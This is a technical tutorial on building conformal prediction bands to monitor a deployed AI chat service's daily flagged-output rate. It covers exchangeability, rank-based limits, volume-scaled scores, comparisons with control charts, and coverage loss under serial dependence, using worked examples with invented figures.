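# Conformal Prediction Bands for Monitoring Deployed AI Systems under Drift and Serial Dependence

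## Deployment metrics, prediction bands and exchangeability

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a prediction by ranking the errors of earlier predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues from the late 1990s onwards. The technique works even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the predictions are bad, although bad predictions get wide margins. It does require every ordering of the observations to be equally likely.

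The operator of an AI system has to judge every day whether it still behaves as it did. Nobody can read every conversation, so operators track a few deployment metrics, which are numbers computed at regular intervals from the live system's traffic. A common one is the flagged-output rate, the share of sampled outputs that a grader marks as undesirable in a given period. Suppose a chat service has recorded this rate for 199 days, and the rate is higher on day 200 than on day 199. The rate changes nearly every day, so a rise alone does not show that the system behaves differently. A prediction band gives a lower and an upper limit for each coming value, so the operator can decide in advance which values count as ordinary and which call for a closer look.

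Factories have used control charts to monitor their processes for a century. Walter Shewhart, who developed the charts in the 1920s, distinguished common-cause variation, which belongs to any stable process, from special-cause variation, which has an identifiable source outside it. His charts usually set their limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, a range that contains about 99.7% of values if they are normally distributed. Process data often aren't, so *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) replaces the three-sigma limits with conformal ones.

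### How a flagged-output rate arises

The rate depends on the traffic, the sample drawn from it, and the grader, which is the classifier, language model or person that decides whether to flag each output. If the chat service samples 10,000 replies in a day and the grader flags 200 of them, that day's rate is 2%.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each grader looks for one type of failure, such as a factual error or a truncated answer. It reads a response, sometimes with the prompt, and returns a pass or a fail with a written reason. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI drew a uniform sample of user turns from ChatGPT traffic and had a language model with a fixed prompt judge the last reply in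 each conversation.

The selection of traffic, sampling noise and the grader can each change the measured rate. The sample rarely draws on all traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. With a sample of 10,000 replies and an underlying rate of 2%, sampling noise alone will put the measured rate between about 1.7% and 2.3% on 95 days in 100. A grader's results can also shift when its underlying model changes. When a vendor upgraded the language model behind one MagicSchool grader, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the staff spent considerable time establishing that the drop came from the measurement.

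Even a grader that never changes distorts the level. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out the distortion for Pinterest, where the graded items are users' posts and not AI outputs, though the arithmetic is the same. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of bad items that the grader catches, and f the share of good items that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

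rθ + f(1 − θ).

When the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. At MagicSchool, a second language model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of grading and did not confirm 94% of them. False flags matter less when comparing one day with another, because a shift in the measured rate beyond sampling noise still means that the true rate has changed, as long as r and f stay constant. If the grader changes, that inference is no longer reliable.

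### Three intervals that look alike

*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Yang, 2026) also presents a monitoring platform with conformal guarantees, but they apply to single answers. For each multiple-choice question, the platform returns a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. This set describes uncertainty about one output and does not help determine whether Tuesday's flagged-output rate was ordinary. A separate service in the platform uses other methods to detect drift, a change over time in the distribution that produces the data.

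A confidence interval is easily mistaken for a prediction band. Pinterest publishes a 95% confidence interval with each day's rate. The interval is meant to contain the unobserved rate that would have resulted if the grader had judged everything users saw that day. A prediction band is meant to contain a number that the operator will observe tomorrow.

If the chat service grades a million replies a day instead of 10,000, the confidence interval around a rate of 2% narrows from about ±0.27 percentage points to ±0.027. The prediction band cannot narrow in the same way, because it also has to cover day-to-day changes in the underlying rate. An operator who used yesterday's confidence interval as a band for today would get more false alarms as the daily sample grew, and with a large enough sample almost every day's rate would fall outside the interval.

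### Exchangeability

Observations Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. The *Exchangeability Tests* page in the documentation of MAPIE, an open-source conformal prediction library, compares this to a fair deck of cards, where another shuffle does not change what a player should expect.

Exchangeable observations need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two observations, each 0 or 1, where (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two observations doesn't change these probabilities, so the observations are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second is 1 with probability 1/2 overall but only 1/4 when the first is 1. Similarly, if a grader's strictness is unknown but constant, each day's rate carries information about every other day's,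 and the days can still be exchangeable. The operator does not have to know how strict the grader is, only that this strictness does not change.

Exchangeability is a stronger condition than stationarity. A series is stationary if its joint distributions do not change when the whole series is shifted in time. Let W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on be independent random shocks with the same distribution, and let the value on day i be Wᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ. This series is stationary because every day's value is formed in the same way. Values on neighbouring days share a shock and have a correlation of one half, while values two days apart are independent. If Tuesday's and Wednesday's values are swapped, the value that follows Monday's is independent of it. The swap therefore changes the joint distribution, so the series is not exchangeable. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) experiment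 on series of this type and consider even this short-range dependence a strong violation of exchangeability.

Independent days with a common distribution are exchangeable, and exchangeable days are stationary, but neither converse is true. Independent days with different distributions are not exchangeable, as when weekends have a different rate from weekdays.

### The rank argument

To use exchangeability, the operator assigns each day a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the day is. The simplest score is the absolute difference between the day's rate and its forecast. In split conformal prediction, the most common variant, the operator fits the forecasting rule on one stretch of data, then keeps it fixed and computes scores on a separate stretch, the calibration set. Because the same fixed rule produces every score, exchangeable days give exchangeable scores.

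Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the coming day, and assume for now that no two are equal. Imagine learning the n+1 values without learning which day each belongs to. Under exchangeability, all (n+1)! ways of assigning the values to the days are equally likely. Pick any rank j. Exactly n! of the assignments give the j-th smallest value to the newest day, because the other n values can then go to the other n days in any order. The newest score therefore has rank j with probability

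n! / (n+1)! = 1/(n+1),

whichever j one picks and whatever the values were. The probability that its rank is k or lower is k/(n+1).

That rank counts the newest score among the n+1, whereas the operator has to fix the limit beforehand, from the n old scores. Let q be the k-th smallest of the old ones. If the new score lies below q, at most k−1 old scores lie below it, and its rank is at most k. If it lies above q, at least k old scores lie below it, and its rank is at least k+1. So the new score stays within q exactly when its rank is at most k, and

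P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n+1).

Let α be the chance of a miss that the operator will accept, and set k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The coverage probability is then at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). If the score is the distance from a forecast, the band runs from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q. For the chat service, with 199 days and α = 10%, k is 180 and the coverage is exactly 90%.

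The "+1" matters when the record is short. Given ten days, the formula gives the tenth smallest score, which covers the next day with probability 10/11, or 91%. Using the ninth smallest, because nine is 90% of ten, would give only 9/11, or 82%. Given eight days, the formula requires a ninth score, so the only band with a 90% guarantee is an infinite one. Ties, which occur when the rates come from counts, do not affect the lower bound of 1−α. They can push coverage above the target, and Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the extra coverage by the probability that the newest score equals one of the old ones.

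### What a monitor gains

If nothing has changed, meaning that the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, an operator who raises an alarm whenever the new value falls outside the band has at most an α chance of a false alarm on any given day. Burger treats this exchangeability as a formal version of the quality engineer's "in-control" process. The same rule can be stated using the conformal p-value. The operator counts the calibration scores at least as large as the new one, adds one, divides by n+1 to get the p-value, and raises an alarm if it is α or less.

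A small α requires a long calibration record. Burger suggests α = 0.0027 to imitate Shewhart's limits, but by the formula for k this requires at least 370 calibration days. The chat service has only 199, so it cannot use this α.

The guarantee is also an average. Marginal coverage is the probability that the band contains the next value, averaged over calibration sets and test days, but an operator has only one calibration set. If the days are independent with a common continuous distribution, the long-run coverage of a band from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. For the chat service, that distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a band that settles at 87% or 93% coverage does not necessarily indicate a mistake. Realised coverage, the fraction of days in a test window that fall inside the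 band, varies even more than long-run coverage when the window is short.

There is no matching guarantee about how soon the operator will notice a real change. An operator who ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 10% of the time would have the same protection against false alarms at α = 10%, but the alarms would be unrelated to real changes. A conformal band does better than random alarms only if the score tends to grow when the service changes and past scores were small enough for the growth to show. If a metric ranges from 1% to 3% on ordinary days, a lasting rise from 2% to 2.5% will mostly stay inside the band. Burger simulated a shift in the mean and found that the conformal chart flagged more of the shifted points than a Shewhart chart did. This is encouraging, but it has been shown only for the simulated processes.

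### Changes to tolerate and changes to report

Much of the research on conformal prediction for time series aims to keep coverage on target while the data change. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that give more weight to relevant calibration days, replace old days with new ones, adjust α after each hit or miss, or shuffle whole blocks of days instead of single ones. These methods suit electricity demand forecasting, where the forecast is the product and a band that loses coverage is defective.

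Maintaining coverage under drift can make a prediction band more or less useful for monitoring. It may mean that harmless changes no longer set off alarms, but it may also mean that the band adjusts to every change in the service, including harmful ones. A band that always contained every value would never raise an alarm. A band that kept coverage at exactly 90% would be hardly more useful, because it would raise an alarm on one day in ten both before and after a change, so an alarm would be no evidence that anything had happened.

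The operator therefore has to specify which changes the band should adapt to and which it should reveal. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases a monitoring method on this distinction and illustrates it with a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the tool still works and an alarm would be unnecessary. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the relation between age and risk has changed, and the hospital should learn of it quickly. Tests that check only exchangeability can raise an alarm in both cases. MAPIE offers a cruder remedy. Its risk monitor raises an alert only if a cautious low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate by more than a tolerance set by the user.

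A change in the daily rate alone is not enough to tell whether the traffic or the model has changed. Suppose 80% of requests to the chat service are about coding, with 1% of replies flagged, and 20% are about health, with 6% flagged. The overall rate is 2%. It rises to 2.5% if health questions grow to 30% of traffic. It also rises to 2.5% if the traffic stays the same but the model gets worse at health questions and the grader flags 8.5% of those replies. Only rates broken down by type of request can distinguish the two cases. Whether the growth in health questions deserves an alarm depends on what the team is responsible for, not on statistics. A team responsible for the model's quality can let it pass, but probably shouldn't if it is also responsible for how much bad medical advice reaches users.

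Records of this kind often depart from exchangeability in four ways. Seasonality makes the distribution vary periodically, so a Sunday is not interchangeable with a Tuesday. A usage shift changes who uses the service or what they ask of it, over months or overnight. A model update alters or replaces the system that produces the outputs. *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark for testing deployed models every day, recorded a slight dip in the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two days before the company announced changes to it. Serial dependence, the statistical dependence between values close together in time, breaks exchangeability even in a stationary series. How serious this is depends on how quickly the dependence fades, which statisticians measure with mixing coefficients. Most operators will want a band that tolerates seasonality and serial dependence, which are normal in a running service,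 but exposes a model update that makes the outputs worse. They may want it to tolerate some usage shifts and expose others.

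## Building a band for a daily flagged-output rate

From here on, the chat service example uses invented figures. The service grades 200,000 conversations a day, and the grader flags about 0.12% of them, or 240. If each conversation had the same chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the daily count would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(200,000 × 0.0012 × 0.9988), or about 15.5 flags. The operator uses 199 days for calibration and 60 earlier days to fit the score, and accepts a 10% chance of a miss.

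The rank argument determines which calibration score becomes the limit. The operator first chooses the time unit, the centre, the score, and whether the band has one limit or two. A poor choice rarely invalidates the guarantee, but it can make the band useless.

### Why days are the unit

An hourly count would average ten flags with a binomial standard deviation of about three, nearly a third of the average, so only a large change would stand out. At α = 10% it would also produce more than two false alarms a day. A weekly count would average 1,680 flags with a standard deviation of 41, or 2.4% of the average. But collecting 199 weeks of data would take almost four years, and a harmful change on Monday would go undetected until the week ended. The daily count, with a standard deviation of 6.5% of its average, is a reasonable compromise at this volume. A service that graded 5,000 conversations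 a day would average about six flags a day and might do better with a weekly count.

The band is built by ranking the 199 days in the calibration record rather than their almost 40 million graded conversations, for two reasons. First, the grader only flags or doesn't flag each conversation, so predicting "no flag" is right 99.88% of the time but doesn't help to decide whether Tuesday was ordinary. Second, conversations on the same day share that day's news, users and software. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out an extreme case in which each of b independent clusters contributes m identical scores. The resulting limit behaves like one calibrated on b scores, however large m is. Real conversations are far less alike than that, but variation that shifts a whole day's rate is common to all 200,000 of that day's conversations, and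 the operator has only 199 days on which to observe it.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) treats the same structure using the example of schoolchildren in classrooms. A classroom corresponds to a day, and the task is to predict an outcome for a child from a classroom that is not in the data. This requires the classrooms to be exchangeable with one another and the children to be exchangeable within each classroom.

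Nobody seems to have published a conformal band for the flagged-output rate of a deployed language model. The closest work ranks individual items. *ConformalGuard* (2026) limits how often a language model used as a classifier wrongly flags a harmless item, such as a legitimate email. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) tracks the running risk of a deployed model when correct labels arrive only occasionally, and tests the method on forest-cover data. Prinster and colleagues' monitor also ranks individual data points. The band below is therefore based on general theory and control-chart practice, without a published trial on this kind of metric.

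### The centre

The simplest centre is a constant, the total number of flags in the 60 earlier days divided by the total number of conversations graded in those days, which is 0.12% here. This gives busy days more weight than averaging the 60 daily rates would. A forecast that uses the day of the week or recent values can replace the constant without changing the rest of the construction.

As long as the operator fixes the centre before calibration, a poorly chosen centre makes the band wider and the misses uneven but doesn't reduce coverage. Suppose the centre were 230 flags when the true mean is 240, and the daily count had a standard deviation of 24.7, a figure explained below. For roughly normal counts, the limit would be about 44 flags from the centre instead of 41. Ordinary days would still fall outside the band 10% of the time, with 8.5% of days above it and 1.5% below.

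Barber and Pananjady distinguish between two kinds of score fixed before calibration, those obtained from entirely separate data and those fitted on the days just before the calibration set. The distinction hardly matters if days are independent, but in a dependent series the first calibration days may resemble the last fitting days, so the fitted centre may suit them better than it will suit day 200.

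### Daily volume and the score

The raw distance between a day's rate and the centre is a valid score, but it doesn't account for sample size. The binomial noise in a rate from 50,000 conversations is twice that in a rate from 200,000. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) gives an example from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes. A chart of the monthly average of a blood-sugar measure put April 2020 above its upper limit. Far fewer children came to the clinic that month, the first of the Covid-19 lockdown. Once the limits took the number of patients into account, the month fell inside them.

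The remedy is to divide each distance by an estimate of that day's standard deviation. The binomial formula alone won't do, because the underlying rate also changes from day to day. Suppose the 60 earlier days all had close to 200,000 conversations, and their counts had a standard deviation of 24.7. The variance is then 610. Binomial noise accounts for 240 of it, which leaves 370 for real variation between days, a standard deviation of 19.2 flags or 8% of the level. As a rate, that is 0.0096 percentage points. Write c for the centre, N for the number of conversations graded that day, and b for the between-day standard deviation. The estimated standard deviation of the day's rate is

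sd(N) = √( c(1 − c)/N + b² ),

and the nonconformity score is

S = |rate − c| / sd(N).

sd(N) is 0.0123 percentage points with 200,000 conversations and 0.0182 with 50,000. With two million it falls only to 0.0099, because b does not shrink as the number of conversations grows.

The estimated standard deviation can be wrong by a constant factor, because only its variation between quiet and busy days affects the band. If the operator overstates every standard deviation by a factor of two, all scores halve, the limit halves with them, and the band is unchanged. Suppose one day in seven, at random, has 50,000 conversations and the others have 200,000. If the rates are normally distributed, an unscaled 90% band would cover about 92% of the busy days but only 77% of the quiet ones. Average coverage would still be 90%, so the formal guarantee would hold even though nearly a quarter of the quiet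 days raised false alarms.

A lasting change in volume would also break the guarantee. Ramos and colleagues calculate that, when scores are absolute values of normal errors, a 10% increase in the spread of the test scores lowers 90% coverage by about three percentage points. In the chat service, cutting the daily sample from 200,000 to 130,000 conversations would increase the spread of unscaled scores by 10%. Scaled scores would be largely unaffected, provided the split between binomial and day-to-day noise is about right.

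Two common ways to allow for variation beyond the binomial are to multiply the binomial standard errors by a constant and to add a separate variance. *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines* uses the first to compare clinics and, as a check, the second, adding a variance between clinics. The formula for sd(N) also adds a variance. The two methods agree if every day has about the same volume, but the multiplier is inaccurate if volumes differ widely. Fitted at 200,000 conversations, the multiplier is 24.7/15.5, or 1.6. On a day with two million, it would give a standard deviation of 0.0039 percentage points, although the underlying rate alone has a standard deviation of 0.0096 percentage points.

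### One limit or two

A two-sided band based on the absolute distance triggers an alarm for both rises and falls. An operator who cares only about rises can instead rank the signed distances and use the 180th smallest as an upper limit. For normal counts on a day of ordinary volume, that limit is about 272 flags, compared with 281 for the two-sided band. If the true level rose by 15%, to 276 flags, the one-sided limit would trigger an alarm on about 56% of days and the two-sided band on about 43%.

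An upper limit alone does not detect falls in the flag rate. A fall may mean that the model has improved, or that the grader has stopped recognising a type of failure. An operator who wants to detect both rises and falls, and doubts that the rate varies symmetrically, can rank the signed scores and use the 10th and 190th smallest as limits. An exchangeable new score lands between them if its rank is from 11 to 190. These are 180 of 200 equally likely ranks, so the coverage is again 90%, with a 5% chance of landing outside the band on each side.

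### The band for day 200

The chat service uses the two-sided band with absolute scores. The table lists six of its 199 calibration days in order of score. The numbers are invented.

| Conversations graded | Flags | Rate | sd(N), in percentage points | Score | Rank of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 243 | 0.1215% | 0.0123 | 0.12 | 19 |
| 400,000 | 455 | 0.1138% | 0.0111 | 0.57 | 86 |
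| 50,000 | 75 | 0.1500% | 0.0182 | 1.65 | 179 |
| 200,000 | 281 | 0.1405% | 0.0123 | 1.66 | 180 |
| 180,000 | 178 | 0.0989% | 0.0126 | 1.68 | 181 |
| 210,000 | 324 | 0.1543% | 0.0122 | 2.81 | 199 |

The day with 75 flags in 50,000 conversations has a higher rate than the day with 281 in 200,000, but it ranks lower because fewer conversations give weaker evidence.

With n = 199 and α = 10%, k is 180, so q = 1.66. The band for a new day runs from c − q·sd(N) to c + q·sd(N). If the service grades 200,000 conversations on day 200, the half-width is 0.0205 percentage points and the band runs from 0.0995% to 0.1405%, or from 199 to 281 flags. With 50,000 conversations it would run from 45 to 75 flags, and with 400,000 from 407 to 553. The operator can set these limits before the grader's results come in, because they depend on the day's volume but not on its flag count.

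Suppose there are 290 flags in 200,000 conversations on day 200. The score is 2.03, which is above the limit, so the operator raises an alarm. If eight of the calibration scores are at least that large, the conformal p-value is (8 + 1)/200, or 4.5%.

### Rare categories and tied scores

Many services also count flags by category, and some categories are very rare. If a category averages one flag a day, more than a third of ordinary days have none, so a lower limit is pointless. If an operator estimates the binomial noise from each day's own rate and b is zero, the score also requires dividing by zero on every day without a flag. The formula above avoids this by using the centre's rate, unless the earlier stretch contains no flags at all. In that case, the operator can add half a flag to the stretch's total, or rank the plain counts if the volume is steady.

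When flags are rare, ties between daily counts are unavoidable. Suppose that of the 199 calibration days, 73 had no flag in the category, 73 had one, 37 had two, 12 had three and 4 had more. The 180th smallest count is two, so the operator raises an alarm at three or more. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean one, the usual model for rare events, that happens on 8% of ordinary days. This is slightly below the 10% the operator asked for, but no whole-number limit comes closer without exceeding it.

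Randomised ranks remove the gap. Let A be the number of calibration scores above the new one, E the number equal to it, and U a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each day and independently of the scores. The randomised p-value is

(A + (E + 1)U) / (n + 1).

Deng and Fu (2026) prove in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that under exchangeability this value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, with or without ties. In the example, a day with two flags has A = 16 and E = 37, so its p-value falls at random between 0.08 and 0.27 and is 0.10 or less about one time in ten. Those extra alarms raise the false-alarm rate from 8% to 10%.

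Deng and Fu examine a shortcut that rebuilds the random interval from the ordinary p-value and the calibration scores without checking whether the new score ties with a calibration score. In a small example with ties, the resulting value is 0.75 or less with probability 0.763, which exceeds the limit of 0.75 for a valid p-value. They also show that when several scores are tested at once, giving the smaller random draws to the larger scores can make even a single p-value invalid.

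Randomising can give two days with identical counts different verdicts, which is hard to defend to the engineer who has to investigate one of them, so the cautious limit seems the better choice for a daily band. Exact p-values are more useful in a procedure that combines evidence over many days.

### The least calibration size

A band is finite only if the rank k exists, that is, if ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ ≤ n. Since n is a whole number, this is the same as (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which rearranges to 1 ≤ α(n+1), or

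n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The p-value leads to the same condition. Its smallest possible value is 1/(n+1), reached when the new score exceeds every old one, so an alarm is possible only if 1/(n+1) is no larger than α. A 10% chance of a miss requires at least 9 calibration days, 5% requires 19, 1% requires 99, and the 0.27% of a three-sigma chart requires the 370 already mentioned. With 199 days, the lowest chance of a miss the chat service can use is 0.5%.

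With the smallest usable calibration set, the limit is the largest calibration score, so one extreme day can raise it enough to hide later problems. Randomising the rule does little to help. With eight calibration days and α = 10%, the ordinary rule can never raise an alarm. The randomised rule can, but chance decides whether a score above all eight triggers one.

Users of control charts are used to much shorter records. Anhøj and colleagues warn that control limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 observations. A chart can be built from so few because its limits use a standard deviation estimated from the middle of the data and rely on the normal curve for the tails. The conformal band doesn't assume a curve, so it needs a record long enough to include observations from the tail.

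### The coverage of one particular band

Most operators will calculate a limit once and use it for months. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) also studies this arrangement. If days are independent, the long-run coverage of such a band has a Beta distribution, which can be derived in a short calculation.

Let F(s) be the chance that an ordinary day scores s or less, and suppose the scores are continuous. The values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage of the band is F(q), which is the 180th smallest of 199 such numbers. It lies at or below a level t exactly when at least 180 of the 199 numbers do, so

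P(coverage ≤ t) = P(Binomial(199, t) ≥ 180).

This is the distribution function of Beta(180, 20), which has mean 0.90. Its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/201, so its standard deviation is 0.021. The result is older than conformal prediction. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects it to the tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks. Ramos and colleagues note that it also holds for days that are only exchangeable, if "coverage" means the fraction of days inside the band over an endless test period.

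At α = 10%, the operator should expect about 36 false alarms in a year in which nothing changes. Under the Beta distribution, the band's true coverage has a 90% chance of lying between about 86% and 93%, which corresponds to an average of 25 to 50 false alarms a year. The operator cannot tell from the calibration scores alone where in this range the coverage falls.

Coverage varies more when the calibration record is shorter. In an example from Ramos and colleagues with 30 calibration scores, coverage falls below 85% with probability about 0.15 and below 80% with probability about 0.04. With 199 scores, the probability of coverage below 85% is only 0.016. Improvement beyond that is slow because the standard deviation of coverage shrinks with the square root of n. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 900 days. Deng and Fu find that randomised ranks do not substitute for a longer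 record, since they fill the gaps between ranks without adding information about the tail.

An operator can choose a higher rank, k, so that coverage reaches the target with a chosen probability and not just on average, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. For at least 95% confidence that the chat service's band has coverage of 90% or more, k must be 187 instead of 180. This raises average coverage to 93.5% and lowers the expected number of false alarms to about 24 a year, but the wider band will miss more small changes.

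The operator can also deal with the spread by adding each day to the calibration set after judging it. If the days are exchangeable and the scores have no ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that misses on different days are independent and that the share of misses converges to α, so an unlucky start does not leave the band permanently too narrow or too wide. However, each bad day added to the calibration set makes the next bad day look more ordinary. For a monitor, a fixed calibration set with a known Beta spread may be preferable, at least until there is a good reason to recalibrate.

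### Control charts and Burger's conformal chart

Control charts offer several ready-made limits for a daily rate. The p-chart, designed for proportions, places its limits three binomial standard deviations from the average rate. The individuals chart instead estimates the standard deviation by averaging the absolute differences between successive days and dividing by 1.128, then places its limits three standard deviations from the mean. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a compromise by the statistician David Laney, who multiplied the p-chart's standard deviation by a factor estimated from the day-to-day differences. Anhøj and colleagues recommend the I′-chart, which divides each difference between successive days by √(1/Nᵢ + 1/Nᵢ₋₁) before averaging, where Nᵢ is the number of outputs on day i. On their data, its limits for proportions matched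 Laney's.

The next table applies these rules to the chat service on a day with 200,000 conversations, assuming daily counts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 24.7.

| Rule | Limits, in flags | Ordinary days outside |
|---|---|---|
| p-chart | 194 to 286 | 6% |
| Individuals chart, Laney's chart or I′-chart | 166 to 314 | 0.27% |
| Conformal band, α = 0.5% | 171 to 309 | 0.5% on average |
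| Conformal band, α = 10% | 199 to 281 | 10% on average |

The p-chart should flag one ordinary day a year but flags about 22, because its formula has no term for variation between days. The problem grows with volume, and at two million conversations a day the same rule would flag nearly half of all ordinary days. Laney introduced his factor to prevent this. For normally distributed data, a chart with a sound estimate of the noise has almost the same limits as a conformal band with a similar α, so that estimate matters more than the choice between the two methods.

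The conformal band is worth using if the data are far from normal. If a metric follows an exponential distribution, a three-sigma upper limit flags 1.8% of ordinary values, nearly seven times the intended 0.27%. The conformal band is based on ranks, so it keeps the intended rate whatever the shape of the distribution.

Burger builds the conformal chart on this advantage. For individual observations, the score is the distance from the median of the calibration points, and similar scores work for the mean or range of a group of measurements. A second version plots each day's p-value against a horizontal line at α, so the operator only has to watch for points below the line. Burger also suggests treating a sudden widening of the band as a warning. For a flagged-output rate, a sudden widening would mostly mean that the service had graded few conversations that day.

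In Burger's simulated shifts, the conformal chart flagged more points than the Shewhart chart with both normal and exponential data. The text gives no counts or false-alarm rates from before the shift. Without those, a reader can't tell whether the conformal chart separates shifted from ordinary points better or just has tighter limits. On normal data, the two charts should have nearly identical limits when α is equal and the record is long, so the extra flags there need an explanation. Burger says the method still needs validation in real manufacturing.

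The choice of centre can also reduce the chart's coverage. Because the median is computed from the calibration points but not the new point, the calibration points lie slightly closer to it on average, which violates the exchangeability of the scores. If n is odd, one calibration score is always exactly zero. For normal data and α = 10%, the loss of coverage is roughly 0.26/n, which is a tenth of a percentage point with 199 days but almost three points with nine, the smallest record the formula allows. The chat service avoids the problem by taking its centre from earlier days. An operator who can't set aside earlier days can use full conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe in detail. For each candidate value of the new day, this method recomputes the median with that value included and scores all n+1 points against it, so it treats old and new points alike.

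Burger's claim that the p-value chart has a "long-run false alarm rate controlled at α" is a more serious problem. With a fixed calibration set, the long-run rate varies from chart to chart, following a Beta distribution around α, and at α = 0.27% the spread is large. With the minimum of 370 calibration days, the limit is the largest calibration score, and the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 370) distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Even if the days are independent, about one chart in seven will have more than twice the intended false-alarm rate, and about one in twenty will have more than three times that rate.

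## How much coverage serial dependence costs

If the chat service's days are exchangeable, the rank argument gives its band exactly 90% coverage. Daily rates are rarely exchangeable, because high rates tend to follow high rates. For example, a news story that brings unusual questions on Monday is often still in the news on Tuesday. Stocker and colleagues give an example with daily temperatures. If the calibration days come from a long mild spell, the forecast errors are small and the band is narrow. If the next day follows a sudden heat spike, it will probably be hot too, and its forecast error may exceed nearly all of those in the calibration set. Such a miss can happen even when the series is stationary, with no change in the climate.

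Split conformal prediction nevertheless often works on such series. If the dependence fades after about ten days, only the last ten of the 199 calibration days carry much information about day 200, and they can move its rank by at most ten places out of 200. The other 189 scores are nearly independent of day 200's score. Their dependence on each other makes the limit less precise, so it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but its average coverage can still be close to 90%.

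### Mixing coefficients

To turn this into a guarantee, one needs a measure of how fast dependence fades. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Let A stand for days 1 to k of a series and B for all days from k+τ+1 onwards, so that τ days lie between them. Let B′ be the same later days taken from an independent run of the same process. The mixing coefficient is

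β(τ) = the maximum over k of TV( (A, B), (A, B′) ).

If β(τ) is 0.005, replacing the real future beyond the gap with an unrelated one changes the probability of any event involving the past and that future by at most half a percentage point. For independent days, β(0) is already zero. A series is β-mixing if β(τ) goes to zero as the gap grows, which happens exponentially fast for the standard autoregressive and volatility models.

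The running example assumes β(10) = 0.005. In a Gaussian autoregression, each day's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous day's plus fresh normal noise, so neighbouring days have correlation φ. When β(τ) is small, it is approximately φ^(τ+1)/π. The assumed value therefore corresponds to φ of about 0.69, which is fairly strong dependence for a daily rate.

### Concentration and decoupling

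Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, replace exchangeability with two weaker conditions. Concentration means that the share of calibration scores below a threshold chosen from the training data is within ε of the true probability, except with probability δ. Decoupling means that a test day falls below such a threshold with the same probability, to within η, as a day independent of the training data. Coverage is then at least

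1 − α − ε − δ − η.

The proof uses the level q that an ordinary score stays below with probability 1−α−ε. By concentration, the conformal limit is at least q, except with probability δ. By decoupling, the new score stays below q with probability at least 1−α−ε−η. The new score therefore stays below the conformal limit with probability at least 1−α−ε−η−δ.

For a β-mixing series, they obtain ε by cutting the calibration stretch into blocks and keeping every other one. The gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent, so a standard inequality for independent averages applies, with an added error term proportional to the number of blocks times the mixing coefficient. The blocks are used only in the proof, so the operator doesn't have to choose them, as they would with methods that shuffle blocks of days to build the band.

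Apart from logarithmic factors, the resulting loss of coverage is of order √(τ/n), plus terms in β(τ). This is pessimistic for a record of 199 days. Even if the days are independent, the concentration argument guarantees only about 77% coverage, while the rank argument guarantees 90%. The concentration proof requires the limit to be close to its ideal value and counts the whole possible deviation as lost coverage, but deviations in opposite directions offset each other in marginal coverage.

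Their experiments are more encouraging. The researchers simulated autoregressive series, forecast each value from the previous 11, and estimated the coverage of a 90% band from 10,000 simulations. Coverage stayed above 89% for autoregressive coefficients up to 0.99, where the correlation takes 69 steps to halve. An earlier version of the work, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), reports coverage of 81% at a coefficient of 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999.

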